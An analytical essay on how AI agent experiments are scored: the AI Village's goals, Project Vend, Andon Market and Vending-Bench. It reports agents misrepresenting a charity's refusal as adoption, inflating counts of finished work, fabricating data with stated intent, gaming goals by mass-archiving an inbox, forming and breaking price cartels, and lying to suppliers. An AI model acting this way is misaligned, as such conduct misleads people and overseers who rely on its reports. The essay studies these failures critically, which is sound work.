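On 20 October 2025 Binksmith gave the agents the vaguest of the three goals. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) records the goal and his message, in which he asked them to work on nothing else "unless you manage to eradicate global poverty!" The goal is clearly meant to make poor people better off, but it has no target or measure, and it doesn't specify whether a small gain for many people is better than a large gain for a few.

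The agents built a benefits screener, a website where people enter details about their household and see which public programmes it may qualify for. Claude Opus 4.1's version worked and covered more than 15 programmes in six countries, but it was behind a password. AI Digest's account records no users for the screener. To reduce poverty, it would have had to reach people who were missing out on benefits, give them correct advice, and lead them to apply for and receive money they wouldn't otherwise have got.

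The agents counted the organisations they had contacted and had more than 50 after the first day of emailing, which was probably too high. Tekofsky writes that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, some to charities about the screener and others to journalists about a puzzle game, the Village's next goal. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody, and the majority contained errors or made-up claims. Nonexistent addresses are a simpler explanation for much of the silence than the suggestion, by the model that wrote AI Digest's account, that charities needed more time to reply.

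One charity, the American development organisation Heifer International, answered with separate refusals to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich thinks the reply was probably automated, while Tekofsky says the two came from different representatives. Heifer only declined the request and explained that its selection procedure was complex. Tekofsky traced how the agents interpreted the refusals, and Kozobarich recorded the largest claim they made.

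| Where the claim appeared | What the agent wrote | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning | The reply shows that Heifer "read and reviewed our tool" | Heifer had declined the request |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's message to the group | Heifer declined, but it "validated" the tool, which is "social proof" | Heifer had not assessed the tool |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's emails to other charities | Heifer finds the tool valuable and has tested its loading speed | o3 had tested the speed |
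| Claude Haiku 4.5's emails | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities are joining | No charity had adopted it |
| Claude Opus 4.1's emails | Heifer has "validated" the tool and is "deploying globally" | Claude Opus 4.1 had its own refusal from Heifer |
| Emails by the end of the campaign | Heifer's teams use it to check eligibility for more than 100 million people, and it cuts screening time by 90% | The tool had no known users |

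The early change from "declined" to "social proof" was decisive because it gave the agents a reason to cite the refusal. They saved this favourable interpretation in memory as an essential part of future outreach, so they had it in front of them whenever they began a new email. On the day they found the refusal in their inbox, they sent follow-up emails that cited Heifer and gave the recipients a "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

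Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both its own refusal and Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim, and it wrote its emails in line with the claim. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, which means holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The group's memory explains how the claim spread better than it explains why the claim grew. In the puzzle-game campaign, no agent had started with a mistaken message, yet most of the Claude agents began inventing things after five to ten emails. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied fictional testimonials. A plausible reason is that the emails were meant to persuade and the agents had no real success to mention. If so, a single agent could make the same kind of error, and the group mainly helps spread it.

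Tekofsky provisionally names Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent because its emails were truthful. But it sent only seven, and the Claude agents often sent about that many before they started to invent things, so the comparison between models is weak.

AI Digest's official account of the campaign repeats the false claim, saying that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the agent that first misread the refusal, wrote the account. If an evaluator gave this account to an LLM judge, the error would affect the score.

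Anyone who read Heifer's two emails could have stopped the claim. A practical rule would require an agent to attach the original message to any statement about another organisation, and a person to read that message before the email goes out. A visitor counter on the screener was the simplest check on the goal itself. A count of zero would have ruled out the 100 million figure, though the counter couldn't have shown that anybody became less poor.

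The agents kept working on the project anyway. They spent the last day of the campaign trying and failing to add two spaces to a configuration file. *The best lack all conviction* describes the agents in the Village in late November, when they were still spending most of their time on software left over from the poverty goal.

In June 2026, newer agents given a similar goal, to reduce global suffering, built a first-aid guide on 14 topics and got it listed on Bing, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026). The guide and the listing are outputs. Measuring an outcome would require finding out whether the guide helped a reader treat an injury better.

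### Searching the agents' reasoning for intent

The emails to charities raised the question of whether the agents had meant to deceive anyone. Tekofsky at first reported that nobody had noticed an agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. AI Digest later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. In some cases the agents gave fake web addresses, and in others they reported actions they had never taken. Casual viewing had apparently missed such cases, which is a good reason to search systematically.

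The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents lie. An agent produces reasoning both when it clicks a button and when it reports a result, and most clicks give it nothing to lie about. A more useful rate would be the share of checkable statements that were false.

Searching for stated intent also misses falsehoods that agents write without stating any intent. AI Digest found no such statement behind the Heifer emails, the most serious fabrications of the three projects. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers for the puzzle game, its reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This doesn't show whether the agent believed it had such numbers.

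When o3 could not find the data it needed, it often made up a plausible placeholder and labelled it as one. The label could disappear when o3 condensed its memory, and o3 would later present the placeholder as real. This can happen without its reasoning ever containing a plan to deceive anybody. Summaries of the reasoning are shorter than the reasoning itself, so they may also leave out the relevant sentence.

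Shi, Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They asked whether earlier studies had found that models usually plan their deceptions in private first because of the models themselves or because of how researchers had tested them. They ran GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gather resources and talk freely, with no mention of deception or strategy. The researchers classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, and 21.65% when the agents competed. Their setting and definition of deception differ from AI Digest's, so the percentages aren't comparable with the 64 cases, but they suggest that the amount of deception researchers find depends heavily on what they look for.

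The search may also miss cases that fit its definition. The true number is about 64 divided by the share of cases it catches, which is 128 if it catches half and 640 if it catches a tenth. To estimate that share, people would have to read a random sample of the summaries that the search did not flag.

For measuring success, whether an agent meant to mislead matters less than whether its report is true. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks that were partly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or a file could not be downloaded. All the agents tended to guess, simulate a result or switch to another source, and then give a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several models created their own file in place of the missing one.

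The value of a self-report depends on how often agents claim success after failing. The chance that a task is done, given that the agent reports it as done, is

P(done | reported) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b),

where s is the share of tasks that agents really complete, a is how often they report success when they have succeeded, and b is how often they report it when they have failed. Suppose agents complete 30% of their tasks, always report their successes, and also report success on 90% of their failures. A report of success then raises the chance that the task is done from 30% to only 32%. If a and b are equal, the report carries no information at all.

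Agents can also err in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up on tasks it could have done because it believed the software was faulty, so an evaluator can't simply subtract a fixed amount for overclaiming. The only way to learn a and b is to check a sample of tasks independently, by opening the form, taking the survey or reading the charity's email. An evaluator who has done that for a fair sample can already estimate how often the agents succeed, and hardly needs their reports.

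## Agents asked to write a benchmark for themselves

In the summer of 2025, AI Digest asked agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit. The instruction, recorded in AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, ends "and test yourselves on it!" It does not specify how many tasks the benchmark should contain, what score would be good or who should do the marking. The agents wrote, took and marked the test themselves, so their own reports were almost the only source of a score. The purpose was presumably to find out how well agents pursue goals that have no obvious end.

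### Ten days of documents

Four agents began work on 18 July. Three of them, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each wrote nearly the same framework with the same name, AIVOP ("AI Village Open-ended Pursuit"). They formed sub-committees and wrote task descriptions, scoring rubrics and a system of categories. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not get its email to work and attributed the problem to Google until Binksmith told it that it was misclicking.

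On 28 July Binksmith wrote to the group that they had "almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs" and that he would love to see them do things. AI Digest describes this period as two weeks, but it was ten days by the day numbers in its account. Excluding weekends, the agents had worked for about six days, or 18 hours.

Claude Opus 4 immediately switched to building small web programs, such as visualisation tools and testing frameworks, at about one every 25 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a simulator for quantum algorithms and an operating system for robots, although the agents had no robot to run it on. From 30 July, o3 tried to recover one deleted row, A-009, from the group's scoresheet. It scrolled through old versions of the spreadsheet for much of the next ten working days and still hadn't reached the right one when the goal ended on 12 August.

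Even with honest marking, these tasks would have revealed little about how well agents pursue open-ended goals. A program that takes 25 minutes to write shows how fast an agent can code, but pursuing an open-ended goal means deciding what is worth doing, keeping at it for days and recognising when to stop. The agents' handling of the assignment was better evidence of those abilities than anything in the benchmark. The agents could also choose tasks that suited them, which agents can't do on a benchmark written by researchers.

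### Fifty tests or a fraction of them

AI Digest reports that Claude Opus 4 had completed 30 benchmarks by 1 August and more than 50 by the end of the following week. But in her review of the year, Tekofsky writes that Claude Opus 4 claimed more than 50 tests "when it had done only a fraction". She gives this as an example of how Claude agents exaggerate their achievements.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the account with the higher figure. Tekofsky's version is more credible, because the organisers can open the agents' files and because the Claude agents later made similar claims to charities. But she gives no number and doesn't explain how anyone checked, so the true figure could be five or 40.

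Fifty programs at 25 minutes each take just under 21 hours, and Claude Opus 4 had about 27 hours over nine working days, so the pace of the work would not have exposed the claim. If the summariser worked mainly from the chat and the agents' notes, it would have found an agent reporting repeated successes at a believable rate. Its summary could then accurately reflect those sources but be wrong about what the agent had done.

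The two accounts also differ on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trying to make a documentary. In the model's account, Gemini tried five recording and editing programs and failed with each one. Tekofsky reports that it produced a low-quality video and a podcast. Both may be true if Gemini eventually found a workaround, but the model's account omits the result. That account was therefore too generous to an agent that boasted and probably too harsh on one that complained. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but if the pattern is real, anyone who compares agents by reading such summaries will partly be ranking them by how confident they sound.

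The error carries over into the group's total, which the model put at about 95 tasks, more than half of them Claude Opus 4's. If Claude Opus 4 had finished only a quarter of its 50, for example, the total would fall below 60, even if every other agent's count was accurate. The headline omits this doubt, though near the end of its account the model does refer to "supposedly completed benchmarks" in documents that other agents couldn't open.

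The summariser is therefore as much a part of the measurement as the scoring rule. An evaluator who relies on one should report which model it was and what it could see, and should test it on claims already known to be true or false. For example, a person could open the files for 20 of the tests that Claude Opus 4 claimed, find the false claims, and count how many the summariser had repeated as fact.

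Outsiders could attempt part of this with the transcripts in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which should show whether Claude Opus 4 did any work on each test. It is harder to establish whether the programs worked, and some of the tests may be impossible to check because of the broken sharing permissions on the agents' documents.

### Why the agents kept going

An agent trying to make a program pass a test can run the test after each change and stop when it passes. An agent told to "design a benchmark" has no such stopping point, because a benchmark can always be improved. A person would usually stop because the deadline is close or because another hour of work isn't worth the time. The agents were given no deadline and lost nothing by working another hour.

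The software also gives the agents no reason to stop, since its cycle of prompt and action keeps "looping forever", in Binksmith's words. Kozobarich quotes a similar explanation from Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote that "My architecture rewards activity" and that the easiest course is to keep posting. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits how the software works.

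The day after the benchmark goal ended, the agents had a holiday, and Binksmith asked them to think of uses for a new tool that would let them ask people to do things in the physical world. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art that satellites could see, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's ideas as "brilliant" and kept adding to them until they had the Global Data Mosaic, a plan for time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and an event that would follow the sun through 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the one before it. For example, a hunt needs locations, and the locations need records.

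Kozobarich says that the idea grew out of control in five minutes. AI Digest's *Holiday*, another account by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the idea growing over two days and identifies o3 as the agent that proposed the scavenger hunt. The five minutes may refer to one burst of messages, and the transcripts could show who suggested what.

In both accounts, the agents did far more preparation than the request to brainstorm called for. They built dashboards, wrote code to process the data and announced a launch on 20 August. For two days, only o3 could open the form for submitting data. After a human found the correct link, most of the agents still couldn't type in the form. The agents had collected no data by the end of the holiday. The tool itself worked, and Gemini used it to get a photograph of a garden.

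Hall's constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, which looks like the same problem, but his description of the experiment complicates the comparison. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how he gave a group of Claude agents a fixed pool of tokens to divide in each session. The agents had different goals and together wanted more tokens than there were, so they had to compromise. They proposed, debated, amended and voted on policies, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went.

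The constitution grew by about 800 words a session until it reached its final length after twelve sessions. By then the agents were spending almost all their debating time on procedural amendments. Their drafting had become so dense that they openly worried about loopholes they could no longer track, but they kept amending the document.

Hall had asked for a constitution, so some of the growth came from the agents following his instructions. They may also have amended the rules to pursue their goal, since the rules helped decide who got the tokens. But Hall later ran a legislature of agents with his students at Stanford and concluded that those agents did not really care about their tokens, which weren't connected to anything real. If the same was true of the earlier group, they were probably not amending the rules to win.

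The classroom legislature had three proposals to vote on and rules that the software enforced, so its agents had no constitution to expand. They failed in other ways, such as bribing agents that already agreed with them. The comparison suggests that a fixed agenda can keep agents from spending most of their effort on procedure, but the two experiments differed in too many respects to show it. Hall says he doesn't yet know which of his design choices in the classroom mattered most, and he wants 20 more runs that vary them deliberately.

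### Stopping too soon

Agents that can't tell when they are finished may also stop early. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, after several short sessions with many technical problems, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. One agent's announcement that it was wrapping up could also lead others to do the same. Tekofsky found that even the better agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

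AI Digest eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. It got Claude Sonnet 4.5 working again, but only after several reminders. Such a nudge is sent whether an agent has given up or has nothing useful left to do, so it may reduce idleness by encouraging needless work.

Agents can also declare success after meeting only the literal terms of a goal. When the Village's goal was for agents to empty their inboxes, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. An empty inbox was a clear signal for "done", but a bad proxy for dealing with the emails, which is usually the point of emptying an inbox.

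If Tekofsky is right, Claude Opus 4 made both mistakes during the benchmark goal. It declared individual tests complete before they were, and it kept adding tests long after a few careful ones would have been more informative. Binksmith's message may have contributed to this. The agents had been treating documents as progress, and after he asked them to do things, they could easily switch to counting finished tasks.

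### How much the vague goal explains

The effect of that message is the best evidence that the wording mattered. The models and software stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4 began building the same day Binksmith made clear what he wanted. However, the original instruction had already told the agents to test themselves. Perhaps they responded because the organiser was dissatisfied, and any reminder would have worked.

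The case of o3 suggests otherwise. Restoring row A-009 was a specific task, and o3 would have known it had succeeded as soon as the row reappeared, but it had no rule for giving up. The next goal, to complete as many online games as possible in a week, at least gave the agents something to count. AI Digest reports that o3 spent that week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. Tekofsky says that both o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets, so this looks like a habit of those models. A vague goal makes the habit harder to notice, because maintaining a scoresheet can pass for work on a benchmark but not for playing games.

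Newer models have lost some of these habits. Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon a goal for spreadsheets, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for a digital museum while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight. But false reports of finished work continued after the 2025 models. In March 2026, AI Digest recorded agents repeatedly reporting GitHub issues (public posts on a software project's page) that didn't exist. The agents then had to work out which of their more than 30 attempts to contact other AIs were real. Agents also continued to overproduce. Claude Opus, for example, flooded ClawPrint with comments during the second fundraiser.

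Prompts can push agents in the same direction. Kozobarich cites TerraLingua, a study in which agents lived in a simulated world, gathered resources and left written artefacts for one another. When the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative, the agents made more artefacts in the short term but put less effort into gathering resources and finding their way around, and their society became less stable. Because the study compared conditions, it is stronger evidence than an anecdote from the Village. It shows that asking for more output can draw effort away from what the agents need to do. Hall's encouragement to write a constitution may have had a similar effect.

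Copying explains the scavenger hunt better than it explains the benchmark. In the hunt, each agent praised the last agent's suggestion and built on it. For the benchmark, three agents from two companies produced almost the same framework, and AI Digest reports that they did so independently. That suggests the agents already shared a habit of writing documents before they influenced one another. But the shared chat does affect what agents choose. When AI Digest repeated the games goal without a shared chat, the agents stayed with whichever game they had found first instead of switching to one that another agent was winning.

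To separate these causes, researchers could give the benchmark goal to an older and a newer model, working alone and in groups of four, with either the original wording or a precise version such as "write ten tasks, attempt each one, and stop on Friday". Running each of the eight conditions five times, for a week at three hours a day, would take 1,500 agent-hours and cost about $17,000 at Kokotajlo's 2025 estimate of running costs. The researchers could measure how many hours pass before an agent attempts its first task, which took up to 18 hours in 2025, and what share of the claimed tasks a person can confirm. If the precise wording shortens the delay for both models, whether they work alone or together, then the vague goal was a large part of the problem. If the newer model starts promptly with either wording, then the problem in 2025 was mostly due to the models.

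## Contests and shops scored by a single number

Some goals have an easily read score, such as games completed or dollars earned. The score shows who is ahead, but it can still be unclear which methods the agents may use and what a high score is evidence of. Four of the AI Village's contests had this problem on a small scale. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has encountered it in real shops and simulated vending machines, where the score is money.

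### The most games in a week

After the benchmark project, AI Digest gave its agents a week to complete as many online games as they could. Seven agents played, according to AI Digest's *Village blog*, and at three hours a day each had 15 hours. An agent's total depends as much on its choice of game as on its skill, though the organisers presumably wanted to see how well agents play. In 15 hours, the same agent could win five games that take it three hours each or 30 that take it half an hour each.

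The agents helped one another find easy games by announcing in the group chat which ones they were beating. Others then dropped their own games and switched to those. According to Tekofsky, the agents that switched ended with higher totals than they would have reached alone.

In an invented example, two agents compete for 15 hours to win the most games. One finds a game it can win every hour, and the other finds a game that takes it five hours. Playing separately, they finish with 15 wins and three. If the second agent reads about the easier game after its first win and switches, it wins ten more games in the remaining ten hours and finishes with 11. The pair's total rises from 18 to 26, but the result is less informative as a contest between two models, because the gap shrinks from 12 wins to four although neither agent plays any better. Part of the second agent's score comes from the first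 agent's discovery. For this reason, Tekofsky says the sharing "backfired on the competition itself".

AI Digest repeated the goal without a shared chat, and the agents kept to their first game. This is one of the few cases where the Village has a proper baseline, and it is good evidence that the chat caused the switching. It is weaker evidence of how much the chat helped, because Tekofsky's review gives neither the totals nor the number of reruns, and an agent that never switches has a total that depends heavily on its first pick. The rerun also suggests a simpler remedy than a group, since an instruction to try three games before settling on one might have given a lone agent most of the same benefit.

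Claude Opus 4 won the contest. Tekofsky adds that it was the only model to show a "skillful" win. She can only have learned that by looking at how the agents played, because all wins count equally.

### Chess, merchandise and an empty inbox

In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player. DeepSeek-V3.2 won that way, which shows that it thought to run an engine but not how well it plays chess itself. Human tournaments forbid engines, but people usually want agents to find the right tool for a job. Whether DeepSeek cheated therefore depends on which tools the rules allowed, and a count of wins doesn't include that. Tekofsky also cites the number of matches played, 15 for Claude Opus 4.5 and eight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a sign that the newer model works faster. That is reasonable, though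 an agent that loses quickly can also play more matches.

In the merchandise contest, each agent ran an online shop and was scored by profit. Claude Opus 4 won with $126, against about $40 for its competitors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the $200 that Tekofsky gives for the whole contest's sales. Four agents were running at the time, and if each of the other three had earned $40, the total profit would have been $246, more than the reported sales. Perhaps the competitors earned $40 together, or perhaps the $200 was profit and one agent earned almost nothing.

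Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been that agent. It spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. The profits therefore partly measure which agent could operate the shop's website, while AI Digest presumably hoped to learn which was best at running a shop. The amounts are also small. If an item earned $8, the $86 gap between first place and the rest would be about 11 items, which a single viewer could have bought. Viewers were often the customers, and for the first half of the contest they could also talk to the agents.

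Gemini 3 Pro emptied the inbox by mass archiving, the clearest case of an agent getting a perfect score while accomplishing little. The organisers could have measured the share of messages needing a reply that got one, but then somebody would have to decide which messages need a reply, and the goal would be vague again.

### One agent against the whole Village

None of these contests was designed to test whether a group outperforms a single agent. The best evidence from the Village is Tekofsky's remark, based on "a few experiments", that a single agent typically did about as well as the whole group.

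If that is right, it matters because the Village was running about ten agents by the end of 2025, and a lone agent uses roughly a tenth of the computing. Under the rule in *PACE*, an equal result from one agent with fewer resources would rule out any gain from communication on that task. But the review doesn't list the goals, the number of runs or how the organisers judged effectiveness, and "typically" suggests that there were exceptions. Even if "a few" means three and the single agent matched the group every time, three runs would be too few to exclude a true match rate as low as 37%, because an agent with that rate would still match the group in all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

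The remark doesn't contradict the games contest, where agents clearly gained from the chat. The same chat also spread belief in the imaginary mailing list. Such gains and losses could roughly cancel out across goals, and an average would then not show that working in a group helps with some tasks and hurts with others.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

Profit seems a more reliable score than any count of wins, since it subtracts costs and depends on customers spending money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI-run shop that the company and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office's chat program. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which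 were to "generate profits" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius lost money in this first phase, in the spring of 2025. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes, a craze among the staff, and sold them at a loss. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but argued that better tools and prompts could fix many of the failures.

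The loss reflects the customers' behavior as well as the agent's. The customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which most vending machine customers don't do. The loss also reflects only part of running a business, because Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with combined sales of more than $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team.

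One case in that report shows how a bank balance can mislead as a measure of success. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After somebody questioned whether this was viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs that its balance was about $1,001 and that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345. It then cancelled the orders. Judged by its balance alone, the shop would have looked solvent throughout, at first because the debts had not come due and later because people had stepped in.

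### What the manager changed

In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But Claudius still couldn't reliably make a profit on even the most popular items, and it needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support" to stack shelves and get out of awkward situations with customers.

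Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as 100 sales a week and had to approve financial decisions. It was brought in to curb discounts and giveaways, and by that measure it worked. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. A refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, so the extra refunds can cancel out the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month, which costs $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would lose $340. These amounts are invented. Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, but it says the business may have started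 making money in spite of the manager. Seymour also made an arithmetic mistake in one message, where it put the gap between $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small.

Claudius and Seymour ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared so many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were keen, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights the two wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, Clothius, designed custom merchandise and seems to have helped more. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job.

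No one can tell how much of the improvement came from having three agents, because Anthropic also changed the model twice, rewrote the instructions and added new software, including a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic believes one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which doesn't require a second agent. Customers had also tired of asking for deals. Running the shop with Seymour in one office and without Seymour in another, with everything else the same, would have provided a useful baseline, though the two offices would still have had different customers.

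Customers can greatly affect a shop's results, as Wall Street Journal reporters showed when they got a vending machine in December 2025. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents, again a shopkeeper and a chief executive, started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke. The reporters were trying to break the system at Anthropic's invitation, so the loss measures the agents' resistance to manipulation more than their skill at running a shop.

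### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that was unlikely, but hoped that better models would make the shop profitable before the lease ran out. They plan to switch to each new model as it arrives, so the shop's profit or loss won't be the result of any single model's work.

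*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, relays a Bloomberg report from that spring that the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, which leaves $250 a day for wages, stock and everything else. If Luna meant sales, the estimate looks too low.

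People do much of the managing. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and handles personnel matters. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an account from the news site SFGate, which described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The account is based on one visit, but it is consistent with the earlier loss.

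In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs, and admits that his own article helps. If he is right, the rent is partly an advertising expense, and Andon Labs could come out ahead even if the shop never makes money. The publicity also affects the shop's results, because some people who buy a candle there are paying to see the AI shop. As with the charity fundraisers, their money is real but is weak evidence of how a less famous agent would do.

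### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs had started with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a vending machine for more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule. A real shop provides only one run per model, and a single run could easily have ranked these models wrongly.

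Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* sets out the current rules. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. Its instructions base its score "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) gives a figure of about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks he lists.

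GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Averages over five or six runs can separate some models, but not those ranked next to each other. Claude Opus 5's average is $245 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, but the margins of error on the two scores are $2,094 and $1,181, so the difference is almost no evidence that Opus 5 performs better.

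The balance also leaves out the fees for running the agent, which are $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. If simulated dollars were real, subtracting the fees would cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

A ranking doesn't show whether Astra's $15,515 is a good result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times as much. That estimate is a useful yardstick, but scores from a few people playing the simulation under the same rules would make a better baseline.

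### Rivals at the same location

In the Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version, each agent has its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and send money, but each gets its own score. They are a group only in that they share an environment.

| Round in 2026 | Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
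| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | outside the top ten | about $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The July Arena balances come second-hand from the Japanese site TechFeed. In both rounds, two models swapped ranks between the solo test and the Arena. The differences are small enough to be luck, since the September round had only four games, but an Arena score also depends on the opponents. Every model with both scores earned less in the Arena than alone. Agents in the Arena split customers that a lone agent has to itself, so the lower earnings don't show that they made one another less competent.

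The agents' dealings with each other in July are more revealing than their balances. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, got its rivals to agree, and immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification for the breach. Inc. Russia reports that management accepted such complaints but never acted on them. Over six games, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across all six games.

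Adding up the balances wouldn't give a fair score for the group either, because an illegal cartel would count as successful cooperation. If every agent keeps to a price-fixing agreement, each agent's profit can rise, and so can the total, but the simulated customers pay higher prices.

### What the balance leaves out

None of the three September models formed a cartel, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected doing so about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers. Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. In another run it claimed a discount that its existing supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. Such lies directly raise the balance the models were told to maximise, and their instructions included nothing to offset that incentive.

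Andon Labs found these cases by reading the agents' messages and reasoning. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This catches more than AI Digest's search for stated intentions in the Village, because it compares what an agent wrote with what it could see.

Honesty and profit have no simple relationship. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but GPT-6 Astra, which the company never caught lying, has the highest score. An evaluator who saw only the balances could not tell whether Astra earned its $15,515 honestly or by deceiving suppliers.

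The simulation lets researchers make comparisons that would take several similar premises and several years with real shops. They can start every model with the same $500, repeat the year five times, and compare an agent working alone with the same agent among rivals. They can also keep every message, and no one steps in to restock the machine as a favor or cancel a disastrous happy hour.

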